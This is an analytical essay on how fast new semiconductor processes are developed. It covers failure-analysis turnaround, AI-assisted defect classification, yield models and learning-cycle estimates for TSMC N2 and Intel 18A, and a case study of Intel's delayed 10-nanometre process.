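The slice then goes into a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through it and can resolve single columns of atoms. The electrons also make the slice emit X-rays that reveal which elements it contains. In the example, an unexpected element at the bottom of the void would finally point to the shortened clean as the cause.

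Zeiss says its machine can prepare ten slices in under eight hours without supervision, or about 48 minutes each (quoted in 3D InCites, *New TEM preparation platform with industry-leading automation yield*, 2024). If finding the spot to slice and the microscope work take a few hours each, an analysis with no queue and no false leads should take about a day. But *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) puts a complete analysis at days to weeks.

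Queues probably account for much of the gap. Engineers from GlobalFoundries and Zeiss, writing in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), describe a workload of several thousand failures a year, or about ten a day. Wrong cuts add to the gap. The engineers often don't know which layer contains the defect, so they can slice in the wrong direction and miss it. Cutting destroys the sample, so after a miss they need another chip with the same fault.

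### What does a slow lab cost?

G. Dan Hutcheson, a longtime chip industry analyst, argues in Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* that slow labs helped push many companies out of leading-edge manufacturing. These companies had centralised or outsourced their analysis to save money, and their average time to get an answer rose from 12–24 hours to 1–2 weeks. He says they risked billions of dollars of development to save less than a hundred million.

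Hutcheson illustrates this with one company that gets answers in a day and another that needs two weeks. The slower company loses 13 days per round, or 91 days after seven rounds, which is a quarter of a year. But he writes that it is a quarter behind "after only 7 days". That is true only if the faster company completes a round every day, which leaves no time to process wafers.

With a short loop that takes a week to run, a round takes 8 days at the fast company and 21 at the slow one. The fast company finishes seven rounds in 56 days and the slow one in 147, a lead of 91 days. With full-flow runs of 120 days, the rounds take 121 and 134 days, and the fast company needs more than two years to build up the same lead. On the article's own numbers the gains are additive, because each round saves the same 13 days, although its title calls them "exponential, not additive".

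A slow lab is therefore a serious problem for short loops but lengthens full-flow runs by only 11%. The delay would matter more if fabs got faster. With a 15-day hot lot, for example, a slow lab would lengthen a round from 16 days to 29.

Hutcheson says that the slow companies fell steadily behind after the 130-nanometre generation and that most had given up by 65 nanometres. He names no companies, and rising fab costs could explain much of the pattern. He is more convincing when he argues that a well-equipped lab costs far less than a fab, so a company in a hurry can afford enough instruments that they sit idle part of the time.

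### What AI has sped up so far

AI's most mature use here is classifying images of defects. In *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Huang, Sieg and colleagues (2025) used more than 7,400 images of 11 defect types from IBM's fab in Albany. Their models reached over 90% accuracy with fewer than 15 images per type. This is useful in development because a new process produces new defects, with few examples to learn from. An Applied Materials manager told Semiconductor Engineering that AI has cut manual review in production fabs by as much as half.

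Kaushik built a system that classifies a defect, proposes causes and writes the report in 48 seconds. Its classifier was 92.1% accurate on 140 test images. But about a third of the images in the dataset were synthetic, and another AI model graded the reasoning about causes, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work in real investigations. The system used a small language model from 2024, and current models would probably reason much better. Even a perfect version would save only the several hours that Kaushik estimates expert review and reporting take. Removing five hours from a five-day case would shorten it by about 4%.

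Choosing where to look and cut could save more time, but the results are mixed. The GlobalFoundries and Zeiss engineers had a machine cut a 10-micrometre-wide block of chip into about 1,700 slices and image each one. This took 15.5 hours, while a person cutting by hand would have needed two or three hours. The machine could run overnight, so it saved labour rather than time. The engineers later estimated that it could have finished in under three hours if they had used what they knew about the defect to choose a smaller volume or larger pixels.

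They also tried five ways of finding the defect automatically by comparing the images with the chip's design. None was reliable without a lot of preparation or manual checking, mainly because a real chip differs from its design in many harmless ways. A separate model that labelled the materials in the images worked on the first sample but not on a second. It had trained on only 25 images, so its failure is weak evidence about what AI can do.

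*AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides where an electron microscope should zoom in on an unfamiliar material, without a set target. The system found rare structures more consistently than random sampling did and ran unattended once someone had loaded the samples. The researchers tested it on general materials rather than chips.

AI would mainly help by reducing the number of cuts and the size of scans. It would not make an ion beam cut faster or reduce the number of electrons a clear image needs. Better hardware can help with that, and Tescan's *Up to 40% Faster Automated TEM Lamella Preparation* advertises one such improvement.

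### Transistors that nobody can see

Newer chip designs make diagnosis harder. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so engineers have usually thinned a chip from the back and watched its transistors through the remaining silicon. Processes with power wiring on the back, such as Intel's 18A, put metal in the way.

The obvious replacement is to probe the circuits with electrons, but electrons need a direct line of sight. According to *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), most high-performance chips will have more than ten metal layers on the front. An ion beam has to cut a hole through them without severing a wire the test depends on. ASM International adds that electron-beam probing needs extensive sample preparation, a vacuum and a way to remove heat. Ke, Tsai and Lin nevertheless used electron-beam probing at TSMC on A16, the company's process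 with backside power (*Die Level Fault Isolation*, 2025).

Other methods don't need a view of the circuit. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* reports using the heat from a fault to locate it in a chip with backside power, although heat spreads sideways on its way out and blurs the location. Siemens offers software designed to locate the fault from test results alone (*Chain diagnosis improvements for the age of backside power*).

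Nanosheet transistors are also difficult because residue between two of their stacked ribbons is invisible from above, and engineers usually have to cut a slice to confirm it. Chipmakers are also researching designs that stack one whole transistor on another, which would hide the lower one completely.

Developing new diagnostic methods takes time, but it doesn't have to delay the node. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes the new procedure Intel developed for chips with both features. Intel had started early by adding backside power to a test chip with an older, proven type of transistor. According to Intel, designers secretly planted errors in that chip, and the fault-isolation engineers found them.

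## How many rounds of trial has a new node needed to reach good yield?

Between the start of full development and volume production, TSMC's N2 had time for about a dozen consecutive trips through the fab, or about 30 if every trip had been a hot lot. These numbers are estimated from dates, because TSMC and Intel report progress by date rather than by round. Both companies run many lots at once, so they carry out far more experiments than this. A developer with unlimited engineering talent would be limited by the number of experiments that have to wait for an earlier result, which is harder to estimate.

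### What counts as good yield?

One defect in the wrong place can kill a whole chip, so large chips are harder to make than small ones. The simplest model assumes that killer defects land on the wafer independently of each other. The number that hit a given chip then follows a Poisson distribution, and the yield is the probability of no hits:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Here *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and D0 is the defect density, the average number of killer defects per square centimetre. A laptop processor might be about 1 cm², and the largest AI chips are about 8 cm².

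| Chip and model | D0 = 0.4 | D0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm², Poisson | 67% | 90% |
| 8 cm², Poisson | 4% | 45% |
| 8 cm², clustered defects | 15% | 51% |
| 8 cm², Poisson, sold with up to one of eight blocks dead | 20% | 83% |

Cutting D0 from 0.4 to 0.1 gives a third more working small chips from the same wafers, but 11 times as many large ones. A process can therefore be good enough for laptop chips while still yielding far too few working big AI chips.

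The last two rows show why large chips have higher yields in practice than the simple model predicts. Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch can put dozens of them on the same few chips, and extra defects on a chip that has already failed don't lower the yield further. Engineers often account for this with the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means heavier clustering. The table uses α = 2, a common choice. Designers also build in spare circuits to tolerate defects. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of about 8 cm², has 144 compute blocks, and the company sells it with 132 or fewer switched on.

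A yield percentage means little without a chip size. Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as Intel's chief executive, made this complaint after Taiwanese media reported in late 2024 that N2's trial yield had passed 60%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*. In the Poisson model, a 60% yield implies a defect density (D0) of 0.51 per cm² for a 1 cm² chip but 0.06 per cm² for an 8 cm² one.

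### Does yield rise with volume or with engineering?

In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that yield rises mainly because people deliberately work to raise it. Economists had often treated rising yields as a by-product of making more chips, which would mean that wafer volume sets the pace and better engineers add little.

Their evidence came from the Berkeley benchmarking programme, which tracked the defect density of new processes quarter by quarter. A companion paper by Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, lists about three dozen of these processes at 18 fabs and summarises an earlier version of the statistical analysis. Defect density fell faster when managers assigned more engineering resources to experiments and organised problem-solving, and production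 volume alone didn't explain how fast it fell. The extra engineering helped with parametric faults, where a step misses its physical tolerances, for example by etching a hole too narrow. These faults are a bigger problem in new processes than in mature ones, because engineers don't yet understand how the settings interact.

The same studies found that a new process slowed the improvement of older ones in the same fab, because it drew engineers away from them. AI could relieve that shortage. But the engineers were running experiments as well as thinking, so the finding doesn't show how much faster they would have learned from the same number of wafers. The management practices measured in the studies also didn't fully explain the differences between companies.

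Fabs that started with a high defect density usually struggled to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. One memory process in the 1996 paper was an exception. The researchers calculated the cost of its working chips from its actual yields and an assumed wafer cost of $1,000, or about $15 per chip before yield losses. In its second month, each working chip cost $1,466 more than at the best fab in the sample, which implies a yield of about 1%. By the eleventh month, the process had the best yield of the eight in the sample.

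A trip through the fab with about 19 masks would have taken four to eight weeks at the 1.4 to 2.8 days per layer that Berkeley measured later in the decade, so the recovery had time for about 6 to 11 consecutive trips. It may have needed fewer, since a yield of 1% often means that one or two severe faults are ruining nearly every chip.

Some of what engineers learn doesn't survive the move to another fab. Hatch and Mowery attribute this to knowledge specific to the place where engineers developed the process. For instance, they may have unknowingly adjusted a recipe to suit a machine that runs slightly hot. According to Appleyard and colleagues, details of failed experiments often exist only in an engineer's notebook or memory, so that engineer has to be present during the transfer. Companies did better when they had a dedicated development fab, put it near the volume fab and bought identical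 machines for both. An AI system that recorded every experiment could preserve the details of failed ones, but engineers would still have to learn the quirks of the new machines by running wafers on them.

### Two projects from the 1990s

Appleyard and colleagues also followed two companies closely, under the invented names Supreme Technologies and Multiplex Electronics.

Supreme planned to have a baseline memory process running in its development fab within two years. It took three. About 90% of the steps were new, compared with 50–55% in a typical new process, and some etching steps needed equipment that did not yet exist. Eighteen months in, the company replaced all but one member of the core team. (Intel later ran into trouble with an overambitious process too, on a much larger scale, at 10 nanometres.)

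Long cycle times caused some of Supreme's delay. Its development fab had only one each of several critical machines, so wafer lots queued for them. The company also sent chips abroad for packaging, where its tiny test batches got low priority, which delayed reliability tests. The development team considered these cycle times a critical impediment. But shorter cycle times wouldn't have fixed two other problems. Managers argued about the size of the memory cell well into the second year, and less than six months before the transfer, they switched the receiving fab to one that used wafers of a different diameter.

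Multiplex kept at least 70% of the steps and equipment from one generation to the next. To avoid combining a new product design with a largely new process, it made its first design on a new generation with a well-understood process and introduced a substantially new process only with a smaller version of that design. It developed each process in a fab big enough to begin commercial production there, running up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's development fabs at the time of transfer.

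Before releasing a process to its largest fabs, Multiplex wanted a defect density (D0) of 0.2 per cm², which would give a 1 cm² chip a yield of 82%. The two fabs then each partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check that they matched, and the company expected the receiving fab to come within 1% of the original yield. Before the transfer, production staff spent six months to a year at the development site.

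A company can also start selling before its yield is good. For the 4-megabit memory chips of the early 1990s, a late entrant could lose more than $100 per chip in its first month because the price had fallen, while poor yield usually cost less than $14 per chip. Development time therefore depends partly on how low a yield is commercially acceptable, and a chip with few competitors and a high price can enter production with far more defects than a cheap one.

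### How fast do yields rise today?

Intel's 18A is the best-documented recent case. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in May 2026 that yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). On 18 November he put the yield at 70%. Rojas (2026) notes in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan didn't say which measure of yield he meant.

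The 7% monthly gain is almost certainly relative, so a yield of 50% becomes 53.5% a month later. Over a year that multiplies the yield by 1.07¹², or 2.25. A gain of seven percentage points a month would add 84 points in a year, which is impossible unless the yield starts at 16% or lower. In Chen's SemiWiki forum thread, *Morgan Stanley reports Intel 18A yield at 50%*, a participant who writes as if from inside knowledge confirms that the gain is relative. The participant also says Intel tracks the yield on Panther Lake, a laptop processor, when it tests the finished wafer. Another post gives the chip's area as about 1.14 cm².

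The thread's title refers to a bank's estimate from around May 2026, which reached the forum third-hand. Combining it with the other figures gives a rough history:

| Date | 18A yield | Basis | Implied D0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 22% | 50% divided by 2.25 | 1.3 |
| May 2026 | 50% | Bank's estimate, relayed online | 0.6 |
| November 2026 | 70% | Intel's chief executive | 0.3 |

The last two rows imply a gain of about 6% a month, so the figures are at least consistent with each other. The implied defect densities are probably too high, because they are calculated as if defects caused every chip failure, including those caused by transistors that were too slow.

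Yield can't keep rising by 7% a month for long. In the Poisson model, that requires D0 to fall by the same absolute amount every month, ln(1.07)/A, or about 0.06 for a chip of Panther Lake's size. Five more months at that rate would take the yield from 70% to 98%. The same fall in D0 would raise the yield of an 8 cm² chip by 60% a month. Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* quotes Intel's John Pitzer as saying that 7% a month is the industry average for a new process, but this is hard to interpret because the percentage depends on chip size. If he is right, Intel has been improving at an average pace from a low starting yield.

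Intel's changes fit the older research. According to MarketBeat, Tan found 18A's yields "quite poor" when he took over in 2025 and brought in the inspection specialists PDF Solutions and KLA. Intel had been trying to improve transistor performance and yield at the same time. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, explained that it then decided to stabilise performance first (TrendForce, *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027*, 2026). That seems sensible, because a change that makes transistors faster can introduce new defects and undo earlier yield work. But 18A output also rose by more than 50% in the second quarter alone, according to Tan and Zinsner's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), so it's impossible to separate the effect of engineering from that of volume in this case.

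According to *The New Intel Trinity* (Hutcheson, 2026), some of the rise in usable output came from a processor shortage that led customers to buy more of Intel's lower-grade chips, but the underlying yield had also improved.

TSMC discloses defect densities, which are easier to compare. AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* reports that N7 was down to 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began, and that N5 had a lower density at the same stage. The rough estimate for 18A a year after its production started is more than three times N7's figure. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that two quarters before mass production, N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 did at that point, despite the switch to nanosheet transistors.

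Such charts don't show whether development got faster. TSMC lines up its curves by the start of mass production, a date it chooses. If a node had taken an extra year to reach a low defect density, TSMC could have started mass production a year later and the curve would have looked just as good.

The next generation appears to be going well at both TSMC and Intel. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC's A14 is ahead of where N2 was at the same stage. Zinsner said in August that defects on Intel's 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nanometres, which dates from the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that inspection machines have changed since then, so Intel may not be counting the same things as defects. Intel plans risk production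 on 14A in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028.

### How many rounds does that make?

Dividing the length of a programme by the length of one round gives a first estimate of the number of rounds. In the table, a round is assumed to take 120 days in the fab for an ordinary lot or 40 for a hot lot, plus a week to measure and diagnose the result.

| Period | Length | Rounds with ordinary lots | Rounds with hot lots |
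|---|---|---|---|
| N2, full development to volume production | 4 years | 12 | 31 |
| N2, launch to volume production | 6 years | 17 | 47 |
| 18A yield improvement, May 2025 to November 2026 | 1.5 years | 4 | 12 |

The four-year figure is the most useful one for N2, since much of the earlier work needed only short loops. Supreme's three years would have allowed about 18 to 32 rounds if its wafers took four to eight weeks, though its clogged development fab was probably slower. In July 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said a generation like A14 now takes five to seven years, as reported in TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). That span includes building the capacity and ramping up to large-scale production, so dividing it by the cycle time would overstate the number of development rounds.

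These numbers are upper limits on how many full trips through the fab could have run one after another, each starting with blank wafers and using the previous trip's result. They don't limit the total number of experiments, because lots can overlap. A fab that started just two development lots a week would run more than 400 in four years. The second lot couldn't use the first lot's results until months later, but it could test something else.

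Engineers can also sometimes test a fix on wafers that are already partway through the flow. In the earlier example, a void forms under a contact on about day 57 of a 120-day flow. To find out whether a different metal recipe would fill the hole despite the residue, they can try it on lots just arriving at that step and test the finished chips 63 days later. A correction to the clean itself takes longer to test because that step comes earlier, on about day 19. Short loops are faster than either. With a one-week loop and a laboratory that returns results in a day, a team could fit more than 180 consecutive rounds into four years.

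Different teams also solve different problems on the same wafers. A manager told Appleyard and colleagues that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve" (a module is a group of related steps, such as etching). If a process has 20 new modules, teams can work on 20 problems in one trip, as long as one fault doesn't hide another. This probably explains how 18A's yield could roughly triple even though there was time for only four ordinary trips. Nearly all of that gain must have come from overlapping work, hot lots and fixes to wafers already in the fab.

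N2's development could have taken well under 12 dependent full-flow rounds if most problems were separable, or more than 12 if TSMC used hot lots for long chains of related problems. Better-chosen experiments could shorten such a chain, but not below the number of faults that can't be seen until another is fixed.

Work to improve yield can itself make the rounds longer. At a conference in March 2026, according to a quote posted by a participant in Chen's thread, Zinsner said Intel's days per mask layer had crept up while it was getting 18A's yields under control, and that it planned to bring them down again once yields were on track. In *Fab Trade-Offs*, a more recent FabTime newsletter article, Robinson explains how this happens. To avoid scrap, engineers may allow only one trusted machine to run a step, and lots then spend roughly twice as long there as they would with two machines. Engineers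 also add inspections, and lots have to wait for the inspection machines too.

Engineers also put lots on hold at a chosen step to review them. According to Robinson, a process engineer is on site for only about a quarter of the hours the fab runs, and is usually busy even then. An AI system with access to the measurements could review most of these lots within minutes at any hour. Waiting for an engineer may be one of the easiest delays in a learning cycle to remove, although lots that need another physical measurement would still have to wait.

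### Which faults can engineers find early?

Systematic faults come from the recipe or the design and recur wherever the same conditions do. Examples are the shortened clean and a pair of wires so close together that they touch whenever the exposure is slightly too strong. A few wafers usually reveal such a fault, and a good enough engineer or model might predict it before running any. More intelligence should help most with these faults, and since parametric faults weigh most heavily on new processes, it should help most early in development.

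Random defects, such as stray particles, are different because nobody can predict where they will occur. Engineers can reduce the number of particles by cleaning machines more often or changing a gas flow, but they need enough wafers to tell whether the change worked. At a D0 of 0.1, a 300-millimetre wafer carries about 70 killer defects. If these were perfectly random, engineers would need about 11 wafers with the change and 11 without it to detect a 10% improvement with reasonable confidence. If defect counts also varied by 30% from wafer to wafer for other reasons, they would need about 70 of each.

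That is still only a handful of lots, which a fab can process in parallel. It does mean that a fab whose wafers vary erratically learns less from each experiment. Intel had this problem on 18A and had reportedly fixed it by July 2026 (Shilov, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, 2026).

Some faults are so rare that they may never appear during development. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one wafer in 1,000, engineers have to run about 3,000 wafers. N2's reported risk production run of 5,000 wafers would almost certainly have revealed such a fault, but would have had only a 39% chance of revealing one that affects one wafer in 10,000. Such a rare fault might not matter much if it ruined a single wafer, but in a furnace it could ruin four full lots.

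Higher volume also exposes problems with machines. Suppose a coating builds up on the walls of an etching chamber and starts to flake after 3,000 wafers. The flaking will take 30 weeks to appear on a development line that sends 100 wafers a week through the chamber, but only three weeks in a volume fab that sends 1,000. Appleyard and colleagues found that volume fabs ran up to ten times as many wafers as development fabs, and that processes often needed changes to calibration and maintenance after they moved to volume fabs.

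Multiplex kept its development engineers on the process through its first commercial ramp, so the people who understood the recipe were there when these problems appeared. A company that wanted to move faster could run thousands of cheap blank wafers through each type of chamber during development. At one wafer every three minutes, 3,000 wafers would take a little over six days.

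## Why did Intel's 10-nanometer process arrive years late?

Intel's first 10-nanometre laptops went on sale in volume in late 2019, about three years later than planned. Intel had tried to pack 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one step, using several unproven techniques that depended on each other, and getting them to work together took years. TSMC reached a similar density about a year earlier in two smaller steps. Intel could probably have avoided part of the delay with better judgment at the start, but the rest seems to have depended on wafer runs.

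### Seven years of forecasts

In September 2012 Mark Bohr, one of Intel's leading process engineers, presented a roadmap that put 10-nanometer chips in 2015, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015*, but Merritt (2012), in *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*, quotes him as expecting them in "2015 or later". Intel set the detailed goals for the process in early 2014. A year later the planned date for the chips was 2016, and De Maesschalck (2015), in *Intel confident it can shrink to 7nm in 2018 without EUV*, reported that Bohr thought the pilot line was going well.

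Five months later, Intel announced the first delay. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, moved the first product to the second half of 2017, according to Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015). He said that date was for millions of units, not samples. He blamed the growing number of patterning steps and changes in materials, and pointed out that the previous two generations had also taken about two and a half years each.

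In January 2017 Krzanich showed a working laptop on stage and promised shipments by the end of the year (Fortune, 2017). Intel did ship a few chips, but they were modest dual-core laptop parts, and the company refused to name the customer (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). These token shipments let Intel say it was shipping 10-nanometre products nearly two years before it could make them in quantity.

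In April 2018 Krzanich postponed volume production from the second half of that year to 2019. Three months later Intel said laptops with 10-nanometre chips would arrive for the 2019 holiday season. The Ice Lake processors came out in late 2019, but only for laptops, according to Digital Trends. Server versions followed in April 2021, and that July Intel said it was making more 10-nanometre wafers than 14-nanometre ones.

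### Why 2.7 times?

Mistry (2017), in *10 nm technology leadership*, a set of slides by an Intel vice president, shows where the extra density was supposed to come from. Circuits consist of standard blocks called cells, and Intel planned to shrink them in four ways:

| Change | Area compared with before |
|---|---|
| Shorter cells (399 to 272 nanometres) | 0.68 |
| Transistor gates closer together (70 to 54 nanometres) | 0.77 |
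| Gate contacts moved on top of the working transistor | about 0.9 |
| One inactive gate between cells instead of two | about 0.8 |
| All four together | about 0.38 |

The first two changes alone would have made the chip 1.9 times as dense. In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich said other chipmakers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.0 times, so this ordinary shrink would have put Intel near the top of the normal range. He called Intel's target of 2.7 times "maybe 20% more aggressive" than competitors' targets, but it was 35% above the top of that range.

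Mistry's slides also explain the reasoning. Patterning a layer several times made each wafer more expensive, so Intel wanted more transistors per wafer to offset the cost. And if generations took longer than two years, a bigger step each time would keep density doubling every two years on average. A step of 2.7 times does this if it takes no more than about 2.9 years, but a bigger step may itself take longer.

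### Printing lines that the scanner cannot print

The scanners Intel used for 10 nanometres shine ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In one exposure they can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. Intel wanted its finest wires 36 nanometres apart.

The process used self-aligned quadruple patterning. The fab prints lines 144 nanometers apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines of film for each printed one. Repeating this gives four lines for each original, 36 nanometers apart. These lines are long parallel stripes, and further exposures have to cut them into the separate wires of a circuit. Krzanich said some features took "four, five, six layers of patterning".

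Each extra exposure adds a mask layer. At 1.5 days per layer, a feature that takes six exposures instead of one adds about a week to the wafer's time in the fab. Five such features would increase that time from 120 days to more than 150.

Each exposure can also be misaligned. A cut has to sever one wire about 18 nanometres wide without damaging the wire next to it. If each exposure had, say, a 99% chance of landing accurately enough on a given chip, ten exposures would all succeed on 90% of chips, but 60 would all succeed on only 55%. In practice, fabs measure the alignment right after printing and can strip the resist and try again, so some misalignments delay production rather than ruin chips.

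Errors in film deposition, as well as in the scanner, can misplace lines. If the film on the sides of the original lines is a nanometre too thick, the gaps between the final lines become uneven, which can look like a printing error.

### New wires, new contacts and too many suspects

Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in the finest wiring. Copper needs a barrier layer to keep it from leaking into the surrounding insulator, and in a very narrow wire the barrier takes up much of the space. Strong currents can also push copper atoms along until the wire breaks. Cobalt needs less of a barrier and withstands current better, but it is a poorer conductor, and chipmakers had little experience using it for wires.

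Another risk was the "contact over active gate" in the third row of the table. A contact to a transistor's gate normally sits off to one side, where a small misalignment does no harm. Intel placed it directly above the working part of the transistor, only about 27 nanometres from the contacts to the transistor's two ends, and it ruins the transistor if it touches either one. To prevent this, the process covers the gate and the neighbouring contacts with different insulators and uses an etch that removes one insulator but not the other. If that etch is slightly less selective than planned, contacts short all over the wafer.

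If a test circuit fails, a cut may have missed, the cobalt may not have filled its trench, or the etch may have gone through the wrong insulator. Engineers usually find the cause by replacing one new step with an old, proven one and seeing whether the fault disappears. Intel often couldn't do that, because the older patterning method could not print wires 36 nanometres apart. The new elements can also interfere with each other, and with five of them there are ten pairs in which this could happen.

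Having several faults at once can also hide progress, keeping yields low for years while engineers fix real problems. If five independent faults each ruin half of the chips, the yield is 3%. Completely fixing one fault raises it only to 6%, so the process still looks hopeless after the team has solved a fifth of its problems. These numbers are invented because Intel never published defect data for the early process.

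### What Intel's leaders blamed

Intel's executives mostly blamed an overly ambitious target. "We think we bit off a little too much," Krzanich told analysts in April 2018. In Intel's *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), the chief engineering officer, Murthy Renduchintala, said the difficulty was delivering "all the revolutionary modules" at once. Bob Swan, the next chief executive, admitted that Intel had set a more aggressive goal just as progress was getting harder, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel's CEO Blames 10 nm Delay on being "Too Aggressive"* (2019). The technical record supports this explanation, though it is a fairly flattering one for Intel to give.

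They also blamed the lack of EUV, which would have replaced many of the repeated exposures. Ann Kelleher, who took over process development in 2020, said in *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher* (Cutress, 2022) that EUV wasn't ready when Intel defined the process. By the time it was ready, Intel could no longer fit it into the design. *What happened to Intel?* quotes Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, as calling the decision not to order EUV machines "a fundamental mistake" and adding, "We were betting against it."

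Both can be right, because they seem to be talking about different periods. No chipmaker was using EUV in volume production in 2016, so ordering machines earlier would not have kept Intel on its original schedule. The lack of EUV also can't explain the whole delay, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process didn't use it either. Deciding not to rely on EUV probably hurt Intel more later, when TSMC had it in production and Intel didn't.

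Immature tools may also have contributed to the delay. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) says that Intel adopted cobalt even though Applied Materials had warned that its machines weren't ready. Intel has not confirmed this. Kelleher said that Intel had abandoned "one or two" of the most difficult features and learned to make the others work, without saying which.

The evidence on slow learning cycles is indirect. Renduchintala called quadruple patterning "complex and time consuming", according to MacSurfer, and Shilov notes that the extra exposures lengthened the manufacturing cycle. But Intel has not published its cycle times from those years, so the number of learning cycles its engineers ran is unknown. If each learning cycle took 120 days in the fab with ordinary lots and a week of analysis, the original plan (early 2014 to late 2016) had room for about seven in a row, and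 the actual development up to late 2019 had room for about 16.

The main problem was that Intel lacked a good enough process, not that it lacked machines. In April 2018 Swan, then finance chief, said Intel had bought 10-nanometre equipment that it hadn't yet put to use.

### Should Intel have changed course?

On the same call, an analyst asked Krzanich why Intel didn't skip 10 nanometres and go straight to 7. He replied that the lessons and roughly 80% of the equipment from 10 nanometres would carry over to 7. He also expected 7 nanometres to go more smoothly because it would use EUV and have a lower target of 2.4.

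Intel's 7-nanometre process was also delayed. In July 2020 the company announced that its yields were about a year behind plan. Krzanich was therefore probably right not to skip a generation, since Intel would have been stuck at 14 nanometres for even longer. The second delay is also a reason to doubt that the density target and the lack of EUV fully explain the first. Intel may also have been bad at planning or at noticing trouble early, though an outsider can't easily tell which.

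The more plausible mistake was not preparing an easier version of 10 nanometres as a fallback. Intel was under little financial pressure to do so. It had its best first quarter ever in 2018 and had raised the performance of its 14-nanometre products by more than 70% since their launch. Renduchintala acknowledged that this strength influenced the timing of 10 nanometres. Some of the delay was therefore a business decision to wait for better yields rather than sell expensive chips early. Even so, Intel's finance chief in 2020 expected the process to be less profitable than the 22-nanometre one from 2011 (Cutress, 2020, *Intel CFO*).

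### TSMC's smaller steps

For its 10-nanometre process, Intel tried to go from 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre to 100.8 million in one step, a 2.7-fold increase. TSMC took two steps to get from 16 nanometres to its 7-nanometre process, which CDRinfo describes as comparable in density to Intel's 10-nanometre one, despite the names. By outside estimates, TSMC went from about 29 million transistors per square millimetre at 16 nanometres to 53 million at 10 and 91 million at 7, increases of about 1.8 and 1.7 times. TSMC's total gain was larger, at 3.2 times, but its engineers could fix the problems of the first step before they had to make the second one work in volume.

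TSMC also chose a slightly easier target for its finest wires, spacing them 40 nanometres apart. That is close to the limit of double patterning, while Intel's 36 nanometres required quadruple patterning. MacSurfer's account, citing SemiWiki, confirms that other chipmakers used double patterning for their wiring at this stage. The four-nanometre difference saved Intel relatively little space but forced it to use a much harder method, which a careful engineer could have recognised in 2014.

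According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, TSMC was starting volume production at 7 nanometres just as Intel announced its 2018 delay. But TSMC's approach required it to develop an extra generation, and customers had to redesign their chips for that generation.

TSMC later overreached too, with its first 3-nanometre process, now called N3B, which needed about 25 EUV layers, some of them patterned twice. In *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, Gwennap expected production chips three years after the 5-nanometre generation rather than the usual two. In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) report that N3B was expensive and yielded poorly, and that many customers avoided it.

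TSMC responded with a simpler version, N3E. It cut the EUV layers to 19, spaced some wires further apart and replaced double patterning with single exposures on several layers. It also returned to the larger memory cell of the 5-nanometre generation. TSMC said these changes reduced complexity and cycle time, and that defect density was better than in the previous generation. N3E entered volume production about a year after N3B. It had lower density and new design rules, so customers who had already designed for N3B had to redo much of their work.

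### How much could Intel have known in advance?

TSMC's dates give a crude estimate of how much of Intel's delay was avoidable. TSMC's first 7-nanometre chips reached phones in September 2018, about two years after Intel had planned to ship 10-nanometre processors and about a year before Intel's Ice Lake. If TSMC was going about as fast as anyone could, roughly two years of Intel's delay came from a schedule nobody could have met at that density, and roughly one year came from Intel's own choices and execution. The comparison is imperfect because phone chips are smaller than laptop processors and run at lower speeds.

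More realistic planning could have given Intel a schedule it could meet, but it couldn't have eliminated the first two years of the delay. Better engineering judgment could have saved some or all of the third year, by spacing the wires slightly further apart or leaving one of the new features for the next generation. Some warning signs were visible in 2014, when Intel knew it would need quadruple patterning and its 14-nanometre process was running late. But Intel had succeeded with ambitious changes before, including the first fin-shaped transistors in volume production, and TSMC's trouble with N3B shows that an excellent engineering organisation can misjudge what is feasible.

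Intel could not have predicted by judgment alone how often cobalt would fail to fill a trench on its own machines, or which of the new features would interfere with each other. It could have answered some of these questions within weeks by running short loops, but others required finished circuits, in some cases thousands of them.

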